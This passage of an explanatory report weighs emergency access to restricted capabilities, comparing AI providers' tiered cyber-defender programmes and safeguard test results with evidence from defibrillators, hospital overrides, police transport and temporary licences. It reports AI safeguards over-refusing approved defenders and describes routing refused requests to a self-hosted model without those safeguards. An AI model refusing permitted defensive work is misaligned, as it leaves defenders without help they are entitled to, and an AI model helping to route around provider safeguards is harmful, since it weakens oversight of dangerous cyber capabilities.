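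Anthropic tested its own tiers on Claude Opus 5.5 using ten challenges that require a model to plan and carry out a cyber operation in several stages, with five attempts at each. Help Net Security reported that the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt for a user without access. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 attempts and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

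ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives a success rate of 67.6 percent with no safeguards, almost the same as the 34 out of 50 under Red Team Access. On these challenges, Red Team Access therefore removed practically every obstacle, while Defense Access kept most of them, cutting completed operations from 34 to four. Anthropic still blocks some actions under Red Team Access, such as deploying ransomware.

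This is some evidence that a provider can give Defense Access after a light check. An impostor who gets in gains much less than one who reaches the next tier, so M, the harm from a false claim in the earlier inequality, is lower. The evidence is limited because Anthropic tested its own product on only ten challenges, and a determined attacker would try more than five times.

Both companies measured offensive work, so neither result shows how often an approved defender is blocked while examining a suspicious file. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates but gave no figure. Anthropic warns that even approved users may be blocked from permitted work. The utility could measure this before an emergency by running the files from an old incident through the model and counting the refusals.

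### Asking for access during the emergency

Suppose the analyst reaches the waterworks at midnight and has never applied to either programme. Neither Anthropic's programme page nor OpenAI's describes an emergency route for unapproved users. Anthropic aims to review Defense Access applications in two days. That is quick for a background check, but longer than the 22-hour break-even wait for diagnosis in the earlier example, and far too slow if the bad water arrives in forty minutes. OpenAI's page gives no review time.

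An applicant whom Anthropic turns down must also wait seven days before applying again. Customers who use its Mythos models through another company's cloud service get access about five business days after approval. An organisation that applies for a higher tier does, however, get any lower tier it qualifies for while the review continues.

If the utility already has Defense Access, its administrator can add people without a new application and with no default limit, so the analyst could start within minutes if she meets the security requirements. However, the page describes this tier as for security teams and other employees, so it is unclear whether an outside volunteer qualifies. The utility should ask Anthropic before an emergency.

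An analyst's own approval may not cover helping a utility. Anthropic's standard approval covers security work on the user's own organisation and independent vulnerability research. Work for a customer needs a further approval, which takes about a week, and anyone who serves customers without it can be removed from the programme. The analyst could argue that a utility she helps for free is not a customer, but she could lose her access if Anthropic disagreed. The restriction resembles the reactor operator's licence, which is valid only at the plant it names.

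OpenAI's rule appears looser on this point. It lets users examine systems they don't own if they have explicit authorisation, which the shift manager could give if the utility allows her to. But OpenAI also limits Daybreak to internal use and forbids users to extend it to outside customers, so a cautious analyst would still want the matter settled in writing.

The utility could avoid the problem by hiring an approved security firm in advance. Anthropic accepts applications for managed services, in which the firm's staff use Claude and the customer receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a similar partner programme, which puts the company's cyber models into security firms' products and services. A contract with such a firm is a form of pre-authorisation, and it would help a small utility more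 than getting approved itself, because the firm also supplies the people who know how to use the model.

Companies can also offer part of a capability to people they haven't vetted individually. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that business customers could use Claude Mythos 5 inside a tool that scans their code for flaws and suggests repairs. Because the tool does only one job, it leaves less room for misuse. It would not help much with an unfamiliar attack, where the analyst doesn't yet know what to ask.

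### Who should grant access?

OpenAI argues for wide access in its plan *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (April 2026). It says that attackers will use whatever tools they can get and that advanced capabilities soon spread beyond the companies that first develop them. If only a handful of partners have the best defensive tools, most hospitals, schools and water utilities go without. OpenAI wants to vet large numbers of defenders and apply stricter checks as the capability becomes more powerful. It would reach small utilities through security firms and government-supported programmes.

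A larger programme has more accounts to steal and more members who might turn out to be dishonest. OpenAI accepts that reduced safeguards add risks, both from misuse and from models that act against their users' intentions. The argument that attackers already have similar tools is also weaker for the best models. Louise Marie Hurel wrote in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that models that developers keep private still had an advantage in the most difficult reasoning about how to exploit a flaw. An impostor who gained access to one of those models would have a capability that is hard to get elsewhere.

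Anthropic began with a much smaller group. It argued in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that a general release would require very robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Such safeguards have to stop attackers without blocking defenders. Until they exist, it makes sense to start with organisations whose repairs protect the most people. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July.

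That number is impressive, but it counts flaws found, which is only the first step in fixing them. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that the reduction in risk was not yet sufficient, and launched a programme to bring models and on-site engineers to the defenders of critical infrastructure. Meanwhile, everyone outside the group bears the risk of waiting. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, estimated at a panel in June that China was only three to six months behind (Broadband Breakfast, *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed*, 2026). If he was right, keeping the group small gains a few months, which is useful only if its members use that time to repair software that everyone else depends on.

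Anthropic and OpenAI are now closer than these arguments suggest. Anthropic opened its lowest tier to individuals in October, while OpenAI reserves relaxed safeguards on its newest models for organisations with Red access. Both check identity first and let only organisations apply for the most offensive capabilities. Much of the remaining dispute is over how quickly each new model should move down the tiers.

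Other critics object to companies making these decisions at all. Even OpenAI's head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, told CNN that the company should not be the sole judge of who gets its tools, according to Gold's *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*. At the June panel, Vaibhav Garg of the internet provider Comcast called for a public and transparent process, because a private one might leave out organisations critical to infrastructure. Hurel asked who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and what people can do if a company denies them access.

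Anthropic has since met part of this demand by publishing its evidence requirements and review times, so a utility can now work out in advance whether it is likely to qualify. OpenAI has published only broad factors, such as trust, risk and intended use. Neither company offers rejected applicants much recourse. Meeting Anthropic's requirements does not guarantee approval, and the remedy it describes is to apply again with better evidence.

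In the RUSI commentary, Hurel proposes agreeing on a shared vocabulary and minimum disclosure now and leaving formal standards until later, in answer to the usual objection that public standards take too long to write. Another risk is that impostors can learn from published criteria which documents to forge. Anthropic reduces this risk by preferring evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry. Hurel also recommends some older information security principles, including giving people only the access they need and only for a limited time. A provider that built an emergency override could apply both by letting the analyst examine the files from one incident for a few hours.

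Some security teams would rather not ask a provider for permission. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, argues that every refusal during an attack delays defenders, while attackers choose a model that doesn't refuse. It wants organisations to run models under their own control, with their own safeguards. Hugging Face did something like this in July, when it switched to a model it could run itself after safeguards blocked its forensic work. A team that runs its own model can also keep working if a provider withdraws access from everyone, as Anthropic did in June.

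This is the fastest option during an emergency, but it needs the most preparation. Cisco Talos concedes that buying the necessary chips can take months and that most security teams lack the specialists to run such a system. A small water utility almost certainly lacks them. Several organisations could share a system, but they would have to agree on the rules, and they would all need the same machines at once if their whole industry were attacked. Cisco is not a neutral observer, since it sells security products and, as Axios reported, is one of the companies that OpenAI allows to build its cyber models into them.

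Talos also suggests a cheaper arrangement, in which a team uses a provider's model for most work and automatically sends any refused request to a smaller model of its own. The utility could rent capacity for the smaller model, which it would rarely need. The utility would have to decide for itself who may use that model, including whether the night shift can give a visiting analyst an account.

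## Experiments with untrained people and restricted tasks

Night-shift staff deciding whether to give a visiting analyst an account need a rough estimate of e_x, the chance that an outsider makes a damaging error. Researchers have watched untrained people use defibrillators, given novices AI models in a laboratory, and asked members of the public whether they could land an aircraft. None of these studies compares certified operators with outside experts in an AI emergency.

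### Untrained people with defibrillators

An automated external defibrillator gives an electric shock to a heart in ventricular fibrillation, a disordered quivering that pumps no blood. The user sticks two pads on the patient's chest, and the device reads the heart's rhythm and works out whether a shock would help. A shock within the first minute works in 85 percent of cases, and each further minute of delay cuts survival by 10 percent, according to figures cited in *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons* (Beckers, Fries and colleagues, 2005).

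In 1999 Gundry and colleagues compared untrained sixth-grade children with professionals at using a defibrillator. Beckers and colleagues report that all the children put the pads in the right area. Beckers's group then ran a larger test in Aachen, Germany, with 236 first-year medical students who had not yet taken any courses. They gave the students a manikin and a training defibrillator with no instruction. Of these students, 226 delivered a shock, in 81 seconds on average. About 86 percent placed the pads correctly, and 94 percent stayed clear of the manikin during the shock.

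A week later, after a 15-minute general lecture on defibrillation, the average time was 57 seconds and 93 percent placed the pads correctly. Every student had both the lecture and a first attempt, so the experiment can't separate the benefits of teaching and practice.

The best evidence from real patients is a trial that Hallstrom, Ornato and colleagues (2004) reported in *Public-Access Defibrillation and Survival after Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. They recruited 993 sites in the United States and Canada, such as shopping centres and apartment complexes, and more than 19,000 volunteers who had no duty to give medical help as part of their jobs. At about half the sites, chosen at random, the volunteers learned cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR, chest compressions with rescue breaths). At the rest, they also learned to use defibrillators, which the researchers installed there.

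At the sites with defibrillators, 30 patients survived to leave hospital out of 128 confirmed cardiac arrests, compared with 15 out of 107 at the other sites. The sites with defibrillators had twice as many survivors (95 percent confidence interval 1.07 to 3.77). They also had more volunteers, which could explain part of the difference, but bystanders gave CPR about equally often in both groups.

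No patient received an inappropriate shock, but people other than ambulance crews shocked only 46 of the patients with confirmed arrests, so a rare error might not have shown up. The recorded harms were mostly stolen defibrillators and temporary distress among volunteers.

Hallstrom and colleagues excluded buildings that already had nurses, police officers or other staff with a duty to respond. They were therefore comparing a trained volunteer with a wait for the ambulance, which is close to the shift manager's choice when the certified operator is away. The ambulance took less than six minutes on average. With the volunteers' defibrillators, the first check of the patient's heart rhythm came only 2.7 minutes sooner, but even that is valuable when harm grows so quickly.

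The volunteers had regular refresher training and a response plan, and the researchers warned against applying their result to places that have neither. Only two of the 45 survivors had collapsed in residential buildings, where people probably took longer to notice the emergency and fetch a volunteer.

### How the device replaces the user's skill

A defibrillator's software decides whether to give a shock, which is the hardest judgement in defibrillation. The American Heart Association's performance goals for this software are stricter about needless shocks than about missed ones. It should advise against a shock in more than 99 percent of readings of a normal rhythm, but need only detect more than 90 percent of fibrillations. An untrained person who attaches the pads to someone who has only fainted will therefore almost certainly be unable to shock them.

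Didon, Jekova and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system with integrated Analyze Whilst Compressing algorithm*, checked one such device on 285 patients in the Paris area. The software advised against a shock in all 16 readings of a normal rhythm. It wrongly advised one in 10 of 1,704 readings of other rhythms that a shock would not help, and it missed fibrillation in 35 of 692 readings. Sixteen normal readings is a small sample, and some of the authors worked for the manufacturer. The users were professional rescuers, but this matters less because the software decides whether to advise a shock.

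Other features spare the user from having to know what to do next. The training device in Aachen started its analysis automatically once the pads were in place and guided the user with spoken prompts and pictures. *Rethinking the 2-minute rule in adult basic life support cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (2025) points out that defibrillators also tell rescuers when to stop and resume chest compressions.

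Small differences in design can have large effects. Beckers and colleagues cite an experiment in which 24 nearly untrained people tried three models of defibrillator. The rate of wrong pad placement was 4 percent with one model and 42 percent with another. In Aachen, three students who had already attended the lecture looked for a shock button on a fully automatic device and switched it off by mistake.

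Users do worse at the tasks the device doesn't handle. In *The impact of drone delivery of an automated external defibrillator* (2025), 12 volunteers gave CPR in a simulation until a drone brought a defibrillator. All of them gave a shock, but they went an average of 110 seconds without giving chest compressions, while the national benchmark allows no more than 10. The study was tiny and half the volunteers had previous CPR training, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is, but it shows that a person can complete the step the device safeguards while neglecting the rest of the emergency.

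Remote help is another substitute for skill. *Can Mobile Videocall Assist Laypersons' Use of Automated External Defibrillators?* (2020) describes a simulation that randomly assigned 90 laypeople to no guidance, a voice call or a video call, with 30 in each group. The video group performed best. People without guidance were slow to switch the defibrillator on and often placed the pads badly, even though most had attended a CPR course.

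This suggests another way for a certified operator two hours away to help. At the waterworks, the engineer could watch the control screen through the chemist's phone and talk her through each step. His skill would be available almost at once, but the utility would still need a rule that let her operate the controls.

### Novices with AI models in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether something close to a restricted AI capability would help untrained people do sensitive biological work. Participants could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the safety filters that normally screen requests.

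The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no hands-on laboratory experience. They worked alone on five tasks, three of which formed the core of a procedure for producing a virus. Participants were randomly assigned to use either the models and the internet (77 people) or only the internet (76 people). All of them received goals but no instructions for reaching them.

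Four people with models (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) completed the core sequence. Nine successes are too few to support a firm conclusion. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with models and 19 percent without. They calculated afterwards that, with success this rare, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

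They then pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. It estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have slightly lowered the chance of success or raised it considerably, but they probably didn't triple it. The most promising single result was in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded with models and 55 percent without. That difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

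The models more clearly helped people start than finish. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of participants with models completed the step than of those without. But the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials. Participants who used them first requested materials sooner than the others, but requested the right ones at about the same rate. In terms of the earlier inequality, the models seem to have shortened D_x, the time before an outsider can act, without clearly lowering e_x.

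A student who gets further through a procedure has made progress even without finishing it, but stopping partway through a change to a live system may be worse than never starting. A half-finished change can leave the dosing agent in a state that neither the chemist nor the engineer understands. A chemist who relied on a chatbot to operate an unfamiliar agent could quickly end up in this position.

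The trial tested models from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 series, and the companies have since released much stronger ones. It is also the only one of these experiments that gave people an AI model, so it is unclear how much a model from late 2026 would help a novice. Laboratory work also depends on manual skills that are hard to learn from text, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful source. An analyst who asks a model to take apart a malicious file doesn't need such skills, so the trial may understate how much models can help her.

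### How well people judge their own ability

A manager who has no time to test a volunteer may ask whether she can do the job. Jordan, Zajac and colleagues (2022), in *Trivially informative semantic context inflates people's confidence they can perform a highly complex skill*, show that watching a short video can make people more confident that they can. They asked people who had never flown a plane to imagine that the pilot of a small aircraft was incapacitated and that nobody else could land it. Some participants, chosen at random, first watched a video of a landing. It was silent, lasted less than four minutes and did not show what the pilots' hands were doing, and a retired airline pilot called it "100% useless" as instruction.

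Participants then rated their confidence from 0 to 100, first in Experiment 1, with 198 people, and then in Experiment 2, with 582.

| Question | Experiment | Video | No video | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could you land without dying? | 1 | 37.8 | 29.4 | 8.4 (0.4 to 16.5) |
| Could you land as well as a pilot? | 1 | 25.3 | 15.7 | 9.6 (2.2 to 17.0) |
| Could you land without dying? | 2 | 34.2 | 28.8 | 5.4 (0.9 to 10.0) |
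| Could you land as well as a pilot? | 2 | 22.4 | 19.2 | 3.2 (−1.0 to 7.4) |

The last result is compatible with no effect. In Experiment 2, Jordan and colleagues varied the order of the questions and found that the video raised confidence only in people who answered the question about surviving before comparing themselves with a pilot. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that a manager could, as a simple precaution, ask a volunteer whether she can do the job as well as the engineer before asking whether she can help.

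Even participants who hadn't seen the video had an average confidence of about 29, roughly double the retired pilot's estimate that such a passenger would have a 10 to 15 percent chance of surviving. That estimate is one person's guess, and a confidence rating isn't quite a probability. Answers also varied widely, and the most common one in Experiment 1 was 0. Knowing that a task is hard doesn't stop people from overrating their own chances, since participants rated the expertise needed for landing at about 4.4 out of 5 whether or not they had seen the video.

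Jordan's thesis, *Semantic context produces overconfidence in one's ability to perform highly specialised skills*, extends the work to 11 experiments with 3,529 people, including experiments on understanding a foreign language. The experiments on landing a plane measured people's confidence but didn't test whether they could do it. Their results also apply more to members of the public than to specialists. A chemist's years of feedback on her judgement about chemistry may have taught her the limits of her knowledge, or may have made her overconfident outside her field.

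### Does expertise carry over?

The defibrillator experiment in Aachen gives a little evidence that related training helps. The 28 students who had trained earlier as nurses, paramedics or emergency technicians took 73 seconds on average to deliver a shock on their first attempt, compared with 83 seconds for the rest.

A week later, after one attempt and a short lecture, the students without medical training took 58 seconds, which was faster than the nurses and paramedics had been on their first try. For this simple task, a little preparation with the function itself helped more than professional experience in a related field. If that also holds for simple AI functions, the utility would gain a lot from letting the chemist practise with the stop function for half an hour before any emergency.

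Hong and colleagues also found that, among people with only the internet, a test of nonverbal reasoning predicted who would succeed at growing cells, while earlier experience in biology did not. However, they had admitted only people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory work, so participants differed little in experience.

Neither study was designed to test whether expertise transfers between fields. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts benefit more from AI models because they can recognise a wrong answer and know what to ask next, but their trial included no experts. If they are right, the benefit depends on whether the expert knows enough about the task to recognise the model's mistakes. The chemist would notice if a chatbot recommended an absurd dose of chlorine, but she might not notice if it gave her the wrong command for the dosing agent.

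### From a guarded task to an open one

Most of these participants had no relevant expertise, so their successes are better evidence about experts than their failures are. A cross-domain expert can almost certainly use a device that schoolchildren use correctly, but an experienced chemist might still succeed at a laboratory procedure that undergraduates failed to complete. The defibrillator trials therefore support opening a similarly simple and well-guarded stop function to experts, while the laboratory trial is weak evidence for keeping experts away from more complicated functions.

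Few AI functions have safeguards as good as a defibrillator's. The Aachen researchers also began by telling each student that the patient was unconscious, was not breathing and had no signs of circulation, and that the device might help. At the waterworks, nobody will tell the chemist that the dosing agent is faulty and that stopping it is the right response. The chemist would have to make that diagnosis, so the Aachen trial leaves out much of what the chemist would have to do.

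The guard in a defibrillator also depends on long study of a small set of heart rhythms. Didon and colleagues could check the software because three emergency physicians had labelled each recording, using an established classification. The researchers left out recordings on which the physicians could not agree. Engineers have no comparable catalogue of the ways an AI agent can fail, so they cannot yet build a check that blocks every harmful command and permits every useful one. They can build such checks for a few known dangers, such as a dose above a fixed limit.

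Errors with a defibrillator also tend to result in no shock, which leaves the patient no worse off than without the device, provided that someone continues CPR. The harm from a wrong change to a running system is not limited in this way. An error rate from a defibrillator trial therefore cannot be used as an estimate of e_x for changing the agent's settings or restarting it.

A direct test would give certified operators and cross-domain experts the same simulated AI emergency, without telling them what was wrong, and count damaging errors as well as successes. It should also include a group in which nobody intervenes until a certified operator arrives, because waiting is the real alternative to letting an expert act. With the error rates from the earlier worked example, 5 percent for certified operators and 15 percent for experts, researchers would need about 140 people in each of those two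 groups for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and a new AI system may not have that many certified operators to recruit.

The utility can learn something useful with far fewer people. It could plant a fault in a copy of the dosing agent, ask the chemist to deal with it, and record how long she takes and what she breaks.

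## Records from hospitals, ambulances and licence waivers

Hospitals, police forces and licensing boards have let outsiders do normally restricted work in real emergencies, and some kept records. These records cover thousands of cases, far more than any experiment on AI emergencies is likely to. But nobody assigned the cases at random, so the people whom outsiders helped may already have differed from the rest. The records also leave out many kinds of harm.

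### How an emergency override works

Suppose the water utility had built an emergency override into its computer system before the security analyst arrived at midnight. It might work like this:

1. The analyst tries to open the dosing agent's logs. The system refuses because she is not approved, but the refusal screen offers an override.
2. The shift manager confirms her identity, and she types a reason, such as "chlorine readings too high, engineer unreachable".
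3. The system opens the logs at once. She can read them but can't change anything or open other files.
4. The absent engineer and the head of security get an alert, and either can cut off her access.
5. Her access expires after four hours unless she makes a new request.
6. Within a few days, a reviewer compares what she opened with the reason she gave. The reviewer may approve her actions, recommend a change to the rules or report her for misuse.

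Immediate access keeps D_x, the wait for the expert, short. The limits and the expiry reduce M, the harm an impostor can do. The alert and the review are meant to lower f, the number of false claims.

Ordinary access control checks permission before the user acts. In 2000 the computer scientist Dean Povey proposed *optimistic security*, in which every access is presumed legitimate and allowed, and people correct any abuse later. An emergency override is a compromise between the two, since the system still refuses by default and the user has to claim an exception.

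The case for optimistic access control is strongest where wrongly refusing access is dangerous. For example, a doctor may need to treat a patient when she has forgotten her access pass or the password server has failed. Peisert and Bishop (2010), in *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control*, describe a balance between too little access, which stops people from doing their jobs, and too much, which invites security breaches. They thought that existing emergency overrides still had gaps.

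Optimism suits only damage that somebody can repair later, such as a changed dose, and not leaked passwords or patients' records.

### When the exception becomes routine

Many hospitals assign access by job, so that a nurse can open the records of patients on her own ward. She may need other records when a patient moves or a colleague asks for help, so hospitals add an override. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the logs of a Norwegian hospital record system. Staff used the override so often, and in so many parts of the organisation, that Røstad and Edsberg no longer considered its use exceptional, and it generated a huge log.

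A hypothetical example shows why this defeats review. If staff use an override 100 times a month and each use takes five minutes to check, one person can review them all in about a day. If they use it 100,000 times, the hospital needs about 52 full-time reviewers. With only one, it can check about 2 percent of uses, so someone who looks up a neighbour's record once has about a 98 percent chance of escaping review. The threat of punishment then does little to keep f low.

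A Norwegian thesis, *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by simulation. It found that a large hospital could not feasibly audit every override, and that checking even a few percent would be a very large job. It suggested that assigning access differently would probably help, and would save much of the time staff spend unblocking information they need for everyday work.

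This suggests a cheaper remedy than hiring reviewers. If nurses on a ward override the same refusal every day, the hospital should probably give them ordinary access to the records it blocks. Reviewers would then have fewer overrides to check and could check them properly. Likewise, if an AI model's safeguards often block approved defenders during routine work, those defenders will use any emergency override routinely too, and an impostor's request will be hard to find among theirs. An AI provider should therefore reduce mistaken refusals before it adds an override.

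Access logs can't show how much the override helped patients. A use that saved a life leaves the same kind of entry as one that only spared a nurse a telephone call. Heavy use also doesn't prove that the hospital had many emergencies, since staff may have chosen the override because it was easier than requesting proper access.

Some harms are also missing from the logs or hard to recognise in them. If an employee opens a record out of curiosity and types a plausible reason, the entry looks legitimate, and the patient may never find out. Someone who uses a colleague's password leaves an entry under the wrong name. The logs would not show harm to a patient whose doctor was refused access and gave up.

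### Police cars as ambulances

Philadelphia has let police officers drive people with gunshot and stab wounds to hospital since the 1980s. The police department's order covers serious wounds to the head, neck, chest, abdomen and groin. Officers must take these patients to the nearest trauma centre, a hospital equipped for severe injuries, without waiting for paramedics.

*Severity-Adjusted Mortality in Trauma Patients Transported by Police* (Band, Salhi and colleagues, 2014) compared patients who arrived by police car with those who arrived by ambulance between 2003 and 2007. In those years the police department gave officers no formal medical training or medical equipment. In the researchers' experience, officers provided no care, not even pressure on a bleeding limb. The study therefore tested whether patients driven to hospital without treatment fared as well as those brought in by paramedics.

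At first the police seem to have done worse. Of the 1,161 patients they carried, 29.8 percent died, compared with 26.5 percent of the 2,961 who came by ambulance. Splitting the patients by type of wound changes the picture:

| | Police | Ambulance |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with gunshot wounds | 90.2% | 73.2% |
| Deaths among patients with gunshot wounds | 32.4% | 33.3% |
| Deaths among patients with stab wounds | 6.1% | 7.9% |
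| Deaths among all patients | 29.8% | 26.5% |

For each type of wound, the death rate was slightly lower among police patients than among ambulance patients, though both differences are small enough to be due to chance. Police patients had a higher overall death rate because a larger share of them had gunshot wounds, which are much deadlier. If police patients had had the same mix of wounds as ambulance patients, about 25 percent of them would have died.

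After Band and colleagues also adjusted for age, sex, other illnesses and injury severity, the odds of death were 22 percent lower for police patients, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 39 percent lower to 1 percent higher. Among patients with severe injuries, the odds were 27 percent lower, and chance is a less likely explanation. The largest reduction, 81 percent lower odds for stab wounds, is based on only seven deaths among police patients.

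A later study, *Association of Police Transport With Survival Among Patients With Penetrating Trauma* (Winter, Hynes and colleagues, 2021), found an even larger raw difference. Among 3,313 patients from 2014 to 2018, about 60 percent of whom were carried by police, 28.4 percent of those carried by police and 17.6 percent of those carried by ambulance died within 24 hours. The researchers then paired patients of similar age, wound, injury severity, consciousness and blood pressure. In the 870 pairs, 24.1 percent of patients carried by police and 24.4 percent of those carried by ambulance died.

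The raw gap of almost 11 percentage points therefore seems to come mostly from differences between the patients. But the matching left out more than half of the patients brought in by police, because they had no close match among the ambulance patients. The similar death rates also don't prove that the two kinds of transport are equally safe, because the interval for the odds of death ran from 41 percent lower with police to 52 percent higher.

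Both studies also compared patients according to their condition on arrival, which partly depends on how they got there. A commentary on the news site PhillyVoice raised this problem about the later study. If paramedics raise a patient's blood pressure, he arrives looking less badly hurt than he was, and the comparison understates how much they helped him survive. If he gets worse while waiting for the ambulance, he arrives looking more badly hurt, and the comparison understates the harm from the delay. Band and colleagues expected the effect of treatment to work against the police in their results, but the overall bias could go either way.

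Neither study had reliable travel times, so neither can show how many minutes the police saved. Indirect evidence suggests that those minutes affect survival. Byrne, Kaufman and colleagues (2022), in *Association Between Geospatial Access to Care and Firearm Injury Mortality in Philadelphia*, studied 10,105 people with gunshot wounds and found that a longer predicted drive to a trauma centre was associated with a higher risk of death.

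Winter and colleagues also found that, among the most severely injured patients, fewer of those brought in by police were dead on arrival, 33.0 percent compared with 40.7 percent in the matched ambulance group. By 24 hours the difference had shrunk to about two percentage points. Faster transport may have brought more people to hospital alive without saving many of them in the end. However, this was one of many comparisons, and the difference on arrival could be due to chance.

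The city later gave every patrol officer a tourniquet to stop bleeding from an arm or leg. According to Penn Medicine's *Philly Police Now Transport 2 of Every 3 Gunshot Victims to Hospital*, overall survival changed little. Winter and colleagues recorded no deaths among the 230 patients whose only injuries were to their limbs, whether police or paramedics drove them. Either the tourniquets were working, or few patients with such injuries were dying before officers carried them.

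The registry behind both Philadelphia studies includes only people who reached a trauma centre. If a paramedic declares someone dead in the street, the registry omits that death. A police officer might drive the same person to hospital, where the death would be recorded among police patients. This could partly explain why 17 percent of all police patients in the later study were dead on arrival, compared with 11 percent of ambulance patients.

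The registry also leaves out harms to anyone other than the patient. Band and colleagues mention officers' exposure to infected blood and the police work they neglect while driving. They also warn that a patient could bleed to death in a police car from an easily compressible wound that a paramedic would have pressed on. A few such cases could go unnoticed in death rates for the whole group.

Some consequences are social and don't appear in the registry, which counts a patient who survives as a success even if that patient avoids the police or the hospital next time. Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, described interviews with young Black gunshot patients, who gave conflicting accounts of how safe they felt when police work overlapped with medical care.

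An exception can also spread to cases it suits less well. *Patient characteristics and temporal trends in police transport* found that police had carried 339 of 28,897 patients with blunt injuries, such as those from car crashes. Deaths did not differ significantly after adjustment, but 64 percent of the police patients had a condition that care before hospital might have helped.

Philadelphia's results may not apply elsewhere. Band told the radio station WHYY, in *Philly police’s ‘scoop and run’ policy may benefit most severely injured*, that they came from a dense city with many trauma centres. In Sweden, police carried only 1.5 percent of patients with severe penetrating injuries, according to *Prehospital transportation of severe penetrating trauma victims in Sweden*. Five of the ten patients they carried died, but ten is too few for a useful statistical adjustment.

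Officers also take over only the driving from paramedics, and a full surgical team does the rest. At the waterworks, a similar arrangement would let the chemist switch to manual dosing and leave the repair to the engineer. The Philadelphia records offer much less support for letting her repair the agent herself.

### Security guards in casinos

Casinos are unusually good places to study emergency help from people outside medicine, because there is usually a guard nearby and someone who sees the customer collapse. *Outcomes of rapid defibrillation by security officers after cardiac arrest in casinos* (Valenzuela, Roe and colleagues, 2000) followed how guards used defibrillators. The study covered 32 casinos over 32 months, and the guards were trained in basic resuscitation, according to Relias Media's *Outcomes with Automated External Defibrillators*.

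According to a summary of the results by the medical reference publisher Skyscape, guards used a defibrillator on 105 people in ventricular fibrillation, and 53 percent survived to leave hospital. Of the 90 people whom somebody saw collapse, 74 percent survived if the first shock came within three minutes and 49 percent if it came later. The first shock came after 4.4 minutes on average, while paramedics took 9.8 minutes to arrive.

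Those survival rates exclude people whose hearts were in another rhythm. A 2025 article, *Cardiac Arrest*, gives the overall survival rate in the casinos as 38 percent, compared with less than 10 percent in most countries. The national figures, however, include people who collapsed at home with nobody nearby.

Speed probably does not explain all of the difference between 74 and 49 percent. A guard reaches someone at a crowded card table sooner than someone in a quiet corridor, and the person at the table may also get chest compressions sooner. Customers who collapse in different parts of a casino may also differ in age or health. With only 90 people, the size of the difference is uncertain too.

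Other evidence suggests that much of the effect is real. *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination* reports that the first shock stopped the fibrillation in 95 percent of patients who received it within two minutes of the emergency call and 75 percent of those who waited more than 16 minutes. This outcome is narrower than survival, but it shows the expected effect of delay on the heart. The randomised trial in *Public-Access Defibrillation and Survival after Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* is stronger evidence that the extra survivors were not just healthier people.

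CBS News quoted Valenzuela as saying that the guards saved 56 lives. This counts everyone who survived, including people who might have lived if the guards had waited for the paramedics. The number the guards saved depends on how quickly the chance of survival falls during the extra 5.4 minutes. If each minute removes a tenth of the remaining chance, about 32 of the 56 would have survived anyway, and the guards saved about 24. If each minute removes ten percentage points, almost nobody would have survived, and 56 is about right. Both calculations are rough, but they show that we can't tell how many lives an outsider saved from a record of successes without estimating what would have happened otherwise.

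Chicago's airports provide a smaller record of defibrillators in public places. According to *Treating critical supraventricular and ventricular arrhythmias*, 18 people there had ventricular fibrillation over two years. In four cases nobody used a defibrillator within five minutes, and all four people died. Rescuers resuscitated 11 of the other 14. In four further cases somebody wrongly suspected a cardiac arrest, and the device gave no shock.

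Those four false alarms are especially useful for designing overrides because they show what happened when a rescuer misread the emergency. A record of only confirmed emergencies omits such mistakes and makes outsiders seem more accurate than they are. Such a mistake does little harm with a defibrillator. An AI company that counted only the real faults its staff had stopped would miss every needless shutdown, which could be much more expensive.

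The casino guards' employers had chosen and trained them for this function beforehand, so in this report's terms they were pre-authorised. Their record is therefore better evidence for training the utility's night staff to use a stop function than for letting an unknown volunteer use one.

### New Jersey's temporary licences

When Covid-19 reached New Jersey in March 2020, the state offered temporary licences to health workers from elsewhere in the United States. Applicants needed a current licence in good standing and had to have practised within the past five years. *NJ Attorney General and NJ DCA Commissioner Issue Guidance* (Wilentz law firm, 2020) reports that the state waived fees, criminal background checks and proof of malpractice insurance. The state aimed to grant each licence within hours of receiving the form. Like the emergency compacts, the scheme still required a licence but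 made it valid in another state.

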